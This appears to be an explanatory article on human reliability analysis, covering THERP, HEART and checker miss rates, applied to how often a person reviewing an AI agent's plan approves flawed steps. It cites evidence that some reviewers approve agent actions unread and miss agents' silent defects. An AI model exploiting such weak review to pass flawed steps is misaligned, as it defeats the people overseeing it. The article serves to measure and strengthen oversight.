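# Estimating reviewer miss rates with human reliability analysis

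## What human reliability analysis measures

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a branch of safety engineering that estimates the probability of human error. For example, an analyst might estimate the probability that someone in a hazardous plant will make a mistake when lining up valves after a pump test. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, calls HRA the predictive study of human errors, typically in safety-critical fields like nuclear power. It is predictive because the estimate usually concerns an accident that has never happened. The term "error" does not imply blame. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), define it as an unwanted action or inaction that departs from expected standards and may put people, equipment or systems at risk.

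The basic quantity is the human error probability (HEP), the number of times an error occurs on a task divided by the number of opportunities for that error.

$$\text{HEP} = \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{opportunities}}$$

Suppose technicians at a group of plants finish 2,000 pump tests in a year and fail to reopen a certain valve after 6 of them. If every test required closing the valve, the human error probability (HEP) is 6/2,000, or 0.003 per attempt. If only 500 tests did, the HEP is 6/500, or 0.012, because the denominator counts only the chances to make the error. HEPs run from about 1 in 100,000 for very reliable actions to 1.0 for certain failure, and Boring puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

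### From a job to a number

Kelly and Boring teach human reliability analysis in three phases: identify the possible errors, model how they fit into the wider risk, and quantify them. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) describe in detail how to do this as part of a larger risk study.

Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, workers had tagged out and de-energized standby pumps, which were then unavailable when the plant needed cooling water, as Forester, Cooper and colleagues (2009) recount in *An Overview of the Evolution of Human Reliability Analysis*. To analyze how a crew returns such a pump to service after maintenance, an analyst first breaks the job into tasks: reopen the valve, restore the power and, some hours later, walk past a control panel where an operator ought to notice a pump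 out of service. There is no agreed rule for how finely to divide a job, which, Boring points out, makes the results of different methods hard to compare.

Next the analyst lists the ways each task can go wrong and gives each one a nominal HEP, the probability tabulated for that type of task before any adjustment. In this example, the nominal HEPs might be 0.01 for leaving the valve shut, 0.003 for leaving the power off and 0.2 for an operator walking past the panel without noticing anything (all invented figures). The analyst then adjusts the HEPs for performance shaping factors, conditions such as time pressure or training that raise or lower an HEP. If a bad checklist doubles the crew's chance of forgetting the valve, 0.01 becomes 0.02.

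The analyst combines the probabilities in an event tree, a diagram that follows the job in order. At every step, the tree branches into success and failure, each with its own probability, and the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities along it.

| Valve | Power | Operator's round | Pump | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left shut (0.02) | Either way | Notices nothing (0.2) | Unavailable | 0.0040 |
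| Reopened (0.98) | Left off (0.003) | Notices nothing (0.2) | Unavailable | 0.0006 |
| All other paths | | | Available | 0.9954 |

So the pump stays out of service about once in 220 jobs. Multiplying the probabilities works only if the failures are unrelated. Where one failure makes another more likely, which HRA calls dependence, the later branches need different probabilities. The operator's round provides most of the protection in this tree, cutting the failure probability to a fifth of what it would otherwise be. On that round the operator is checking someone else's work, and HRA has tables of probabilities for checkers as well as for the people who turn the valves.

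### Why analysts needed such numbers

By the mid-1960s, the US Atomic Energy Commission judged a reactor design by whether it could survive a fixed set of "credible" accidents. Forester and colleagues describe the doubts that arose about this approach. A chain of failures, which the rules did not cover, might be more likely than the single failure they did cover. As more reactors began running, even improbable accidents could add up to a real public risk. An early government report had calculated the consequences of an implausibly severe release of radioactive material, but its authors conceded that the result meant little without a probability. They believed the probability was exceedingly small but did not know how to estimate it.

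Analysts could not estimate the rate of rare reactor accidents by counting them. If a certain accident happens once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, a fleet of 100 reactors will produce one about every thousand years. Analysts could, however, count the smaller failures that lead to an accident, such as a pump failing to start or a technician leaving a valve shut. Probabilistic risk assessment uses event trees and similar diagrams to combine the rates of these failures into an estimate for a rare event that nobody has seen. The method needs a probability for every branch, including the branches that depend on what people do.

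Data on people in real emergencies were scarce, so HRA generalized from whatever figures existed, often well beyond the settings they came from, and filled the gaps with expert judgment. Boring thinks the approach proved useful as data accumulated. It still relies on extrapolation, and more so the more a new task differs from those already studied.

### A short history

Estimates of human error rates began with weapons research at Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, which was studying human error in aircraft weapons systems in the 1950s. Alan Swain, a human factors engineer there, presented an early version of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a symposium in 1962. *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) described the method as an extension of earlier quantitative work on reducing error in industrial production. For the rest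 of the 1960s, Swain and colleagues collected error data, mainly on nuclear weapons assembly, in what they called the Sandia Human Error Rate Bank.

Human reliability analysis was next applied to reactors, in the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400. The study was the first large-scale probabilistic risk assessment, and it used an early form of THERP for the branches that depended on human action. According to Forester and colleagues, its analysts found neither methods nor experts ready for their questions, which all took the form "What is the probability that the operators fail to...?", but they supplied figures for a few cases anyway. A later review by the Lewis Commission criticized the study for thin data, trouble with time scales, no allowance for operators who recover from an error, and uncertainty about how people behave in an accident. Six months after that review,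 the crew at Three Mile Island misunderstood the state of the plant and shut off the water going into the reactor's cooling system.

Swain and Guttmann (1980) published a draft of the full THERP method for comment, titled *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. The final version, from Sandia National Laboratories, followed in 1983 under the same title. Besides supplying probabilities, it was also meant to help users identify equipment and procedures likely to cause errors, so they could be fixed.

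Many methods followed. Boring cites a 2009 review that counted 39 distinct methods. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART) works from a short list of broad task descriptions. Kelly and Boring date it to 1986, while Forester and colleagues cite a 1988 publication. SPAR-H, a simplified method derived from THERP, reached its standard form in 2005. More recently, the NRC has developed IDHEAS-ECA and compiled human error data to support its numbers.

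After Three Mile Island, researchers focused less on slips, such as skipping a line in a procedure, and more on mistakes, where a crew does the wrong thing because it has misread the situation. Forester and colleagues observe that many of the newer methods rely on expert judgment, because the context of a mistake is hard to reduce to a table with a few multipliers. The older table-based methods survived partly because they are easy to use, and in 2012 Boring still described THERP as the most widely used method of all.

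### Misses, false alarms and flaws

In HRA, a checker is a person who inspects someone else's work. Here, a reviewer is a person who examines the steps of an AI-generated plan before they are carried out. Either can err by passing something bad or by rejecting something good. Suppose a reviewer examines 100 steps, of which 10 are flawed.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
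| Flawed steps | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Sound steps | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| All steps | 16 | 84 | 100 |

Three rates come out of this table:

- The **flaw rate** is the proportion of steps that are flawed before review: 10/100, or 10%.
- The **miss rate** is the probability that the reviewer passes a step, given that the step is flawed: 3/10, or 30%.
- The **false alarm rate** is the probability that the reviewer rejects a step, given that the step is sound: 9/90, or 10%.

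The miss rate is an HEP, and its denominator is the number of flawed steps, because a sound step gives the reviewer no opportunity to miss a flaw. Here the reviewer missed 3 of the 10 flawed steps, so the miss rate is 30%. Dividing the 3 misses by all 100 steps is an easy mistake. It gives 3%, which is the share of all steps that are flawed and get through (flaw rate times miss rate), and this depends as much on the AI as on the reviewer. If the same reviewer checked a better planner with a flaw rate of 1%, that share would fall to 0.3% even though the reviewer was no better at catching flaws.

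HRA's checking tables give only the miss rate. They don't include how often a checker wrongly rejects good work, which is a serious gap for judging a reviewer overall, because a person who rejects every step has a miss rate of zero and is useless. The tables also can't supply a flaw rate for an AI's plans, which has to come from testing the AI.

### A person approving an AI's plan

In the case considered here, an AI system writes a plan of many steps, and a person reads each step and approves or rejects it. The question is how often that person will approve a flawed step.

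Something close to this already exists in AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through software tools. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) catalogues the forms of approval in current products. Some only let the user allow or deny an action. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it, and the coding agent Devin lets the user attach comments when reviewing a plan. The platform in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), built for scientific computing, lets agents edit files freely inside the user's project but asks for confirmation each time before an agent submits a workflow.

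*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that, of 86 deployed systems, 68% run at most ten steps before a human intervenes and 74% rely primarily on human evaluation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, November 2026), a paper on agents that work through long tasks, cites these figures, but they are somewhat weaker than they first appear.

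Pan and colleagues had 306 valid survey responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or in a pilot. All questions were optional, and 60 respondents answered the one about steps, so the 68% is about 41 systems and the 47% with a limit of four steps or fewer is about 28. The question was how many steps can run "until user input is required", and that input need not be approval, since a user might just be answering a question or giving the next instruction. The 74% is 23 of the 31 respondents who answered a question about what gave them confidence in the quality of their system's output. The human options included expert review, crowdsourced ratings and red teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points). Respondents could tick every method that applied, so their answers don't support the word "primarily", which both papers use.

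None of this measures how many systems have a person approve every step. Pan and colleagues' interviews with 20 teams come closer. In one case, an agent recommends responses to software incidents and engineers carry them out. Some systems that face outside customers require human approval at critical steps. The survey closed in October 2025, which is a long time ago for this technology, and Pan and colleagues advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. The evidence supports only the modest claim that people were closely involved in the work of many deployed agents in 2025.

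A newer survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), covers approval directly, though only among developers who use coding agents. Of the 203 surveyed in August and September 2026, 63% required an approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% also reported that they often approve at least one type of action without close review, and this was about as common among those who read the agent's code carefully (61%) as among the rest (67%). These are self-reports, and the sample is not claimed to be representative. They still suggest that an approval is weak evidence of review, and a reviewer who approves steps without reading them has a miss rate of 1 on those steps.

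### What a designer would do with a miss rate

Small error rates compound over long plans. Wang and colleagues give the standard example, in which each step is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, and the chance that the whole plan is correct drops below one half at 69 steps. If a reviewer checks every step and each rejected step gets a sound replacement, the chance that all 69 steps are sound rises from 50% to about 71% with a miss rate of 0.5, and to about 93% with a miss rate of 0.1. Wang and colleagues caution that multiplying the step probabilities gives only a baseline, since agents sometimes recover from errors and errors can depend on one another. Even so, a designer needs an estimate of the miss rate to tell whether the plan fails about three times in ten or less than once in ten.

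That figure affects how long a plan one person should review, whether a second reviewer is worth paying for, and which steps are too dangerous to leave to human approval alone. Review is also expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two agent systems that differed by only 0.3 percentage points in unaided accuracy but needed 39.2% and 29.6% human review to reach the same reliability target.

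The miss rate is also hard to see from inside a running system. Until something breaks, a log of approvals looks the same whether the approved steps were sound or flawed. Asking the reviewers doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing its silent defects. The designer is in roughly the same position as the reactor analysts of the 1960s, who had a human branch in the tree and no count to put on it. HRA has had numbers for people who check other people's work since the early 1980s, but it is unclear whether any of them apply to a person who reads a plan written by an AI.

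## How THERP rates a person who checks another's work

In a THERP event tree, the branch where a checker fails to notice an error is labeled with the checker's miss rate. The 1980 draft handbook from Sandia National Laboratories lists miss rates for four kinds of check, each with a lower and an upper bound.

| Kind of check (1980 draft) | Miss rate | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with a checklist or written procedure | 0.10 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
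| Routine, without written materials | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.9 |
| Special, short-term, one of a kind | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Hands-on, with special measurements | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.5 (as printed) |

An analyst with a real plant to assess should take the numbers from the final edition of 1983 instead.

The first row covers everyday checks, such as watching over a colleague's shoulder or reading through a list or procedure that someone else has written. The checker misses one error in ten. Without written materials the rate doubles, because an item is easier to overlook when nothing prompts the checker to look at it.

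The 0.05 estimate is for checks outside the routine, such as when an operator asks a colleague to look at something or a supervisor watches a novice. Swain and Guttmann expected people to be more alert on such occasions. The hands-on check has the lowest miss rate because a checker who takes a measurement with an instrument is doing nearly the same job as the original worker and should be nearly as reliable. Its upper bound of 0.5 is probably a misprint for 0.05, the upper bound the draft gives for other estimates of 0.01 with the same lower bound.

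The draft's general figure for omitting a routine step or doing it wrongly is 0.003. If a colleague then checks the work against a written procedure, with a 0.10 chance of missing the error, the chance that the error happens and survives is 0.003 × 0.10, or 0.0003. People in the industry often objected that workers get careless when they know someone will check them, so a plant might do better without checkers. In this example, the plant would do better only if being checked made the worker more than ten times as error-prone, and Swain and Guttmann knew of no such case.

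THERP gives little or no credit to people who check their own work. It assigns a second checker a miss rate of 0.5 because two checks of the same work are not independent.

### Where the numbers came from

Swain and Guttmann admit that they had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants. The 0.10 comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which assigned a 10% chance of error to monitoring someone else's work. Five years later, Swain and Guttmann had found no data that warranted changing it. They derived two of the other rates by halving it for special checks, because of the extra alertness, and doubling it for routine checks without written materials, but they cite no experiment for either adjustment.

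They did have a set of studies of factory inspectors, plus their own experience of weapons production. The inspectors found 30% to 90% of the defects, so their miss rates ran from 0.10 to 0.70. Miss rates were higher where 1% or fewer of the items were defective, where inspection was passive, and where a unit could have several types of defect. They were lower where defects were more common and where the inspector took an active part in production or was looking for only a few well-defined faults.

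THERP's miss rate for a routine check with written materials is at the low end of the factory range, and its rates for special and hands-on checks are lower than any in that range. Swain and Guttmann justify this by saying that checking in a nuclear plant is generally less passive than inspecting on an assembly line, and that plant checkers usually know what they are looking for. That is reasonable for a valve that should be open and is shut, but plant errors are also rare. The draft puts the error probability for routine tasks generally between 0.001 and 0.01, and factory inspectors tended to miss a larger share of defects when defects were this rare. A general miss rate of 0.10 therefore looks optimistic.

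For some valve work, where the worker may have operated the wrong valve, the draft instead sets the checker's miss rate at ten times the worker's error probability, up to a maximum of 0.9. An operator choosing among similar-looking manual valves has a 0.005 chance of changing the wrong one, so the checker has a 0.05 chance of missing that error. Swain and Guttmann took the factor of ten from factory studies that compared workers with the people checking them. The rule makes some sense if whatever confuses the worker, such as a bad label, also confuses the checker. But it also implies that checkers are better at catching rarer errors, and the inspection studies found the opposite for rare defects.

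Plant records were not enough to calculate a checker's miss rate, which requires counting both the errors caught and the errors missed. US plants had to report certain events to the regulator, but an error that a colleague caught in time usually led to no event and so to no report.

The handbook therefore borrowed data from other industries, military work and laboratory experiments. It ranks the kinds of source by their relevance to nuclear plants and notes that the more relevant kinds generally had less data. Some of the conversions were drastic. For example, the handbook reports that Payne and Altman multiplied laboratory error rates by 0.008 in 1962 to get rates for certain maintenance tasks.

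### What the checker can see and expects to see

All four rates assume that the checker can directly observe the state of the thing being checked, with no interpretation. Reading the meter on a torque wrench satisfies this condition, since the reading either matches the required value or doesn't. The table has no row for a checker who must judge whether the engineers chose the right torque. The condition will matter a good deal for plans written by an AI.

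A checker who trusts the worker expects the job to be done properly, and so may miss even a plainly visible mistake. Swain and Guttmann treat this expectation as a main reason checkers do badly, and their chapter on valves has several examples.

When operators close a valve for maintenance, they hang a tag on it. A checker confirming that the valve is fully closed will probably look only for the tag, so the draft's miss rate for a valve that stopped before closing fully is 0.5. When the valve goes back into service, operators remove the tag, and the checker has to look at the valve itself. The miss rate is then ten times the operator's own error probability, or twenty times if the valve has no position indicator. Even without an indicator, the miss rate is no more than 0.2.

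A tag can also keep people from noticing that a valve is in completely the wrong position. Suppose an operator arrives to close a valve that a colleague has already closed and tagged. He expects to have to turn it, so he does, which opens it, and he adds a second tag. The draft gives the maintainer who comes next a 0.5 chance of missing the error. Even two tags would probably not make the maintainer suspicious, because a valve often carries several.

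The effect is strongest for supervisors who have given a direct order. By the draft's estimate, operators fail to carry out a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom check. If the operator forgets to reopen a valve, the probability that the supervisor continues to believe it is open is 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is the chance that something other than a check by the supervisor reveals the failure.

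Swain and Guttmann halve the miss rate when an operator checks a maintainer's work rather than a fellow operator's, because they thought operators would take more care over an outsider's work. An analyst who knows that checkers are watching a novice closely can also use the rate of 0.05. Swain and Guttmann warn that nobody can predict this extra care in the abstract, so the analyst needs evidence of it at the plant in question.

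### Checks that nobody carries out

A miss rate describes a check that someone actually performs. Swain and Guttmann describe a required check that mostly wasn't performed, at an assembly plant that strongly emphasized quality. At certain stages, the assembler had to call an inspector to watch him tighten a part with a torque wrench. The inspector was supposed to look up the correct torque in his own procedures, watch over the assembler's shoulder, and say whether he agreed with the torque applied. Done that way, the check should catch nine in ten wrong settings.

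The assembler called over his friend Joe, who asked what the torque was supposed to be. The assembler told him, then pulled on the wrench while looking back at Joe instead of at the meter, until Joe said it was OK. Together they had done one person's job, and nobody had checked it. An analyst who gave this inspection the usual 90% credit would have estimated the probability of a wrong torque at a tenth of its true value.

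To allow for such cases, let *s* be the probability that the check doesn't really happen, and *m* the miss rate when it does. A flawed item gets through either because nobody checked it or because somebody did and missed the flaw:

$$P(\text{pass} \mid \text{flawed}) = s + (1 - s)m$$

With *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 0.1, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, nearly three times the rate in the table. Replacing the routine check with a hands-on one, for which *m* is 0.01, only lowers it to 0.208. The result can't fall below *s*, however good the checking is. In Joe's case *s* is 1, so the miss rate makes no difference. Approving a step of an AI's plan without reading it also counts toward *s*.

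The draft has a separate table for estimating *s*. It covers administrative control, the draft's term for how far people at a plant follow the plant's rules about checking, procedures and the like. These are some of the table's entries.

| What people fail to do (1980 draft) | Probability of failure | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Start a check | 0.001 | 0.0005 to 0.005 |
| Carry out a plant policy when nobody checks on them | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
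| Use written calibration procedures | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| Use written maintenance procedures when available | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 |
| Use a checklist properly | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Swain and Guttmann based these figures on their experience at several plants and thought them conservative. The checker's miss rate depends heavily on which row is used. If *s* is the 0.001 for starting a check, a routine checker passes 10.1% of errors, compared with 10% if no checks were skipped. If people treat the check as more paperwork, as they do a maintenance procedure, *s* is 0.3 and the checker passes 37%. The 0.001 doesn't cover Joe, since he did start the check.

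Using a checklist properly means doing one step and ticking it off before starting the next. The 0.5 is the estimated probability that a person fails to do this, often by doing several steps and then ticking them all at once. Some reviewers of the draft thought even this estimate was too optimistic.

Using that 0.5 as *s* would be a mistake, though, because someone who ticks in batches has still done some of the work. For operators who tick in batches on a long list of valves, the draft uses the error rate for a list with no tick boxes, which is 0.01 instead of 0.003. If half the operators tick in batches, the average is 0.0065. By the same approach, a checker who misuses a checklist would get the 0.20 miss rate for checking without written materials. If half the checkers misused their checklists, the average miss rate would be 0.15.

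Rules and penalties did not guarantee that people followed procedures. Managers at one plant insisted that technicians follow written procedures step by step, and the punishments for not doing so included loss of pay. Swain and Guttmann often saw skilled technicians there only glance at the procedures, and much of the time the book was open at the wrong page. The problem eased only after a rewrite cut the excess words. Another plant had an excellent system of numbered tags, but when the man in charge of it was too busy, he sometimes removed tags from valves that nobody had yet put back in position.

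People are more careful when their own safety is at stake. The draft estimates that a maintainer with no written list fails to check a valve once in 100 times if its position can't hurt him, but only about once in 1,000 times if it can. The handbook calls these figures speculative.

More recent simulator records suggest that people in control rooms leave most errors uncorrected. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports error counts from the training sessions of licensed operators in South Korea. In digital control rooms, the crews made 251 errors, and the operators or their colleagues corrected 65 of them, leaving 74% uncorrected. In older analog control rooms, crews left 69% of 128 errors uncorrected. In the digital rooms, 44% of errors in gathering information went uncorrected, compared with 87% of errors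 in carrying out actions.

Park and colleagues follow a method that counts every error as an opportunity for recovery, whether or not anyone had the job of checking that action. Their figures therefore mix absent checks with failed ones and aren't miss rates in THERP's sense. If the miss rate were 0.10, then by the formula above, 74% uncorrected would mean that about 71% of the errors had no real check. The data aren't enough to tell whether absent checks explain the 74% or the miss rate is much higher than 0.10.

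### How wide the bounds are

Swain and Guttmann intended the bounds around each HEP to mark the 5th and 95th percentiles, so that the true value should fall between them nine times in ten. They set the bounds by judgment. Bell and Swain caution in the 1983 guide to the method that the bounds are not statistical confidence limits.

The starting point was how much workers differ from one another. The psychologist David Wechsler had compared output in factory jobs and found that the best worker rarely produces more than three times as much as the worst, leaving aside the most extreme 0.1% at each end. L. W. Rook of Sandia looked at six months of production defects from a large electronics plant and found a ratio of about two to one for errors. Swain and Guttmann allowed a little more for nuclear plants. They assumed that a worker at the 95th percentile is four times as likely to err as one at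 the 5th, and that error probabilities follow a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. The middle 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

$$\sigma = \frac{\ln 4}{2 \times 1.645} \approx 0.42$$

In a test during the Reactor Safety Study, replacing one plausible distribution with another of a different shape made no material difference to the predicted availability of safety systems.

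The bounds in the tables are wider than four to one because they also cover what the analyst doesn't know about the particular plant, its management and how well the borrowed data fit. For a routine check with written materials, they run from 0.05 to 0.5, a ratio of ten to one. The upper bound is five times the estimate of 0.10 and the lower bound is half of it, so the checker's miss rate could be much further above the estimate than below it. Even if the worker's error rate is exactly 0.003, the chance that the worker makes an error and the checker misses it could be anywhere from 0.00015 to 0.0015.

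In the 1983 edition, a single error factor replaces the separate bounds. The analyst divides the median HEP by the error factor to get the lower bound and multiplies by it to get the upper bound. For example, Bell and Swain use an HEP of 0.003 with an error factor of 3, which gives bounds of 0.001 and 0.009. The four-to-one spread among workers corresponds to an error factor of 2. With an error factor of 5, the upper bound is 25 times the lower.

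This works well only for small probabilities. An error factor of 5 on an HEP of 0.5 would give an upper bound of 2.5, which isn't a probability. The 1980 draft limits upper bounds to 0.999, and for HEPs above 0.5 one of its rules calculates the bounds from the chance of success instead. With an HEP of 0.9, the chance of success is 0.1. Doubling 0.1 to 0.2 gives a lower bound of 0.8 for the HEP, and dividing 0.1 by 5 to get 0.02 gives an upper bound of 0.98.

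### Adjusting for stress and skill

The HEPs in THERP normally apply to an experienced person working at a comfortable pace. For other conditions, the analyst multiplies the HEP and its bounds by a factor that depends on the level of stress, the type of task and whether the person is a novice (someone with less than six months in the job). One type of task, called "dynamic," involves making decisions or keeping track of several things at once.

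| Stress (1980 draft) | Step-by-step, experienced | Step-by-step, novice | Dynamic, experienced | Dynamic, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | × 2 | × 2 | n/a | n/a |
| Optimum | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 |
| Moderately high | × 2 | × 4 | × 5 | × 10 |
| Extremely high | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 | HEP = 0.25 |

Swain and Guttmann could find no objective data to derive the multipliers for moderately high stress, so they used judgment. They assigned this level of stress to most events that shut down the reactor, and to work in radiation areas that requires special protective clothing.

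Extremely high stress instead replaces the HEP with 0.25, whatever the task, with bounds of 0.03 and 0.75. That figure rests on two sets of military research. In one, an investigator interviewed aircrew who had survived emergencies in flight, including 153 aircraft commanders. In the other, experimenters led soldiers to believe that their own lives were in danger or that they had endangered others. The worst kind of reactor accident, a large loss of cooling water, had never happened, so there were no operators to study.

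When people are short of time and see that their first attempt at a fix has failed, Swain and Guttmann double the error probability with each further attempt. An error probability of 0.2 rises to 0.4, then 0.8, and the next attempt is certain to fail. Swain and Guttmann also considered halving the error probability after a mistake in calm conditions, when people take extra care, but left this out of their analyses because it could make people look too reliable.

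The 1983 edition keeps the multipliers of 2 and 5 for experienced people under moderately high stress. Bell and Swain show how such adjustments multiply together. In their example, an operator has to remember three tasks outside the control room during an emergency, and has a 0.01 chance of forgetting each one. Stress doubles this to 0.02, and wearing protective clothing doubles it again to 0.04. They concede that some analysts might find this much caution unreasonable.

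For checkers, the more likely problem is boredom, which THERP counts as very low stress. The adjustment for it doubles the error rate, which would raise the rate for a routine check with written materials from 0.10 to 0.20. The draft reserves this adjustment for people who find their whole job dull, often because they are overqualified, not for those with an occasional tedious task. Swain and Guttmann mention traffic studies in which very bright people made poor cab drivers because they daydreamed and had more than their share of accidents. Doubling would be wrong for rates that already allow for boredom, such as the draft's rates for walk-around inspections, because it would count boredom twice.

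The larger multipliers don't suit checkers. The multiplier for a novice doing a dynamic task under moderately high stress is 10, which raises a typical worker's error rate from 0.003 to 0.03. It raises the miss rate of a routine checker with written materials from 0.10 to 1.0, which means missing every error. Without written materials, the checker's miss rate rises from 0.20 to 2.0, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

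## How HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA adjust for conditions

THERP lists many small tasks, each with its own error rate, and has only a few adjustments for working conditions. HEART, SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA instead start from a handful of broad task types, and analysts spend most of their effort describing the conditions, which can raise an HEP a hundredfold. None of these three has a nominal HEP specifically for checking another person's work, so an analyst has to treat a check as an ordinary task done under particular conditions.

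### HEART

Jerry Williams first proposed HEART in 1985, according to *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016). The analyst begins by choosing one of nine generic task types. Each has a nominal HEP with 5th and 95th percentile bounds.

| Type | Task | Nominal HEP | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.97 |
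| B | Change or restore a system's state in one attempt, without supervision or procedures | 0.26 | 0.14 to 0.42 |
| C | Complex, needing a high level of comprehension and skill | 0.16 | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| D | Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.13 |
| E | Routine, highly practiced and rapid, needing little skill | 0.02 | 0.007 to 0.045 |
| F | Change or restore a system's state by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 | 0.0008 to 0.007 |
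| G | Completely familiar and well designed, done often by a skilled and motivated person with time to correct errors | 0.0004 | 0.00008 to 0.009 |
| H | Respond to a system command, with an automated supervisor that interprets the system's state accurately | 0.00002 | 0.000006 to 0.0009 |
| M | Anything that fits no other description | 0.03 | 0.008 to 0.11 |

A routine check at a plant might count as type D, whose error probability of 0.09 is close to THERP's 0.10. A check that takes real understanding looks more like type C. Type F includes "some checking", but only as part of a task done by following a procedure. An analyst who used its 0.003 for the checker would get a miss rate thirty times lower than with type D.

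The analyst then goes through a list of 38 error producing conditions, HEART's name for harmful performance shaping factors. Each has a maximum multiplier, ranging from 1.02 to 17 in the original list. These are the ones most relevant to someone reviewing work.

| Error producing condition | Maximum multiplier |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with a situation that is important but rare or new | 17 |
| Too little time to detect and correct errors | 11 |
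| Low signal-to-noise ratio (what matters is hard to pick out from what doesn't) | 10 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 |
| Distraction or interruption (added in 2016) | 4 |
| Little or no independent checking of the output | 3 |

The last row concerns the person whose work goes unchecked, but it also implies a minimum miss rate for checkers. If removing a check at most triples the errors that get through, the check was stopping at most two thirds of them. Its miss rate was therefore at least 0.33, more than three times THERP's figure for a routine check with written materials.

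A condition rarely applies in full, so the analyst also judges how much of it is present, as a proportion *P* between 0 and 1. With *E* as the maximum multiplier, the formula is

$$\text{HEP} = \text{nominal HEP} \times \prod_i \left[(E_i - 1)P_i + 1\right]$$

If *P* is 0 the bracket equals 1 and the condition has no effect, and if *P* is 1 the bracket equals *E*.

In a common teaching example, an operator at a process plant has to isolate a bypass line. The procedure makes this a type F task, with a nominal HEP of 0.003. The operator is fairly inexperienced, usually doesn't follow the correct procedure and is unaware of the hazards this creates. There are rumors that the plant will close, and local managers want to keep it running despite overdue maintenance. The analyst picks five conditions that apply.

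| Condition | *E* | *P* | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Must unlearn one technique and apply its opposite | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| Mismatch between perceived and real risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflict between immediate and long-term objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The effects multiply to about 90, so the HEP is 0.003 × 90, or 0.27. Multiplying the bounds for type F by the same 90 gives a range of 0.07 to 0.63. Retraining the operator in the right technique is the first fix to make, because it would remove the factor of 6 and lower the HEP to 0.045, while better morale would hardly change it. Williams intended HEART as much for choosing fixes in this way as for prediction.

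### The evidence behind HEART's multipliers

Bell and Williams went through about 25,000 papers, abstracts and internet sources to see whether thirty years of research supported the multipliers. They kept a study only if it had at least ten participants in each condition, used people representative of the working population and reported errors. They excluded studies that measured only reaction time, because turning a delay into an error rate requires further assumptions. This left 180 papers, an average of fewer than five for each of the 38 conditions.

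Bell and Williams concluded that 32 of the 38 conditions and their multipliers were fit for purpose, but they passed a multiplier even when there was no new evidence for or against it. For example, nobody had systematically studied the conflict between short-term and long-term objectives, so its multiplier stayed at 2.5. The review was also not independent, since Williams invented HEART and his company paid part of the cost.

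They revised the other six, all upward.

| Condition | Old multiplier | New multiplier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High emotional stress | 1.3 | 2 | A few studies, with ratios from 1.02 to 2.2 |
| Inconsistent displays and procedures | 1.2 | 3 | A few studies, one with a ratio of 2.2 |
| Poor or hostile environment | 1.15 | 2 | Research including a ten-day study of cold, with ratios of 1.9 and 1.4 |
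| Disrupted sleep | 1.1 | 1.2 for every 24 hours of lost sleep | A considerable amount of research |
| More team members than the task needs | 1.03 | 1.2 | One new study, of driving tests, with a ratio of 1.29 |
| Age, for recall, recognition and detection | 1.02 | 1.16 for every ten years | About 15 papers |

The driving test study compared people tested alone with people tested with another candidate in the car, which is weak evidence about control rooms. For each condition, Bell and Williams looked at how the results clustered, then estimated the worst case, which explains why some of the new multipliers are higher than the ratios they cite.

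They also added two conditions, distraction and time of day. Distraction can raise the HEP by a factor of up to 4, which surprised them because they thought most people would expect a major disruption to raise it far more. The HEP is 2.4 times as high at the worst hour, around three in the morning, as at the best, around four in the afternoon.

Bell and Williams are more confident about which conditions matter, and in what order, than about the size of each effect. Their example is that time pressure, which multiplies the error rate by 11, is much worse than boredom, which multiplies it by 1.4. The boredom multiplier matters more for a checker who does the same inspection all day, but the methods disagree about it, with THERP using 2 instead of 1.4.

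### SPAR-H

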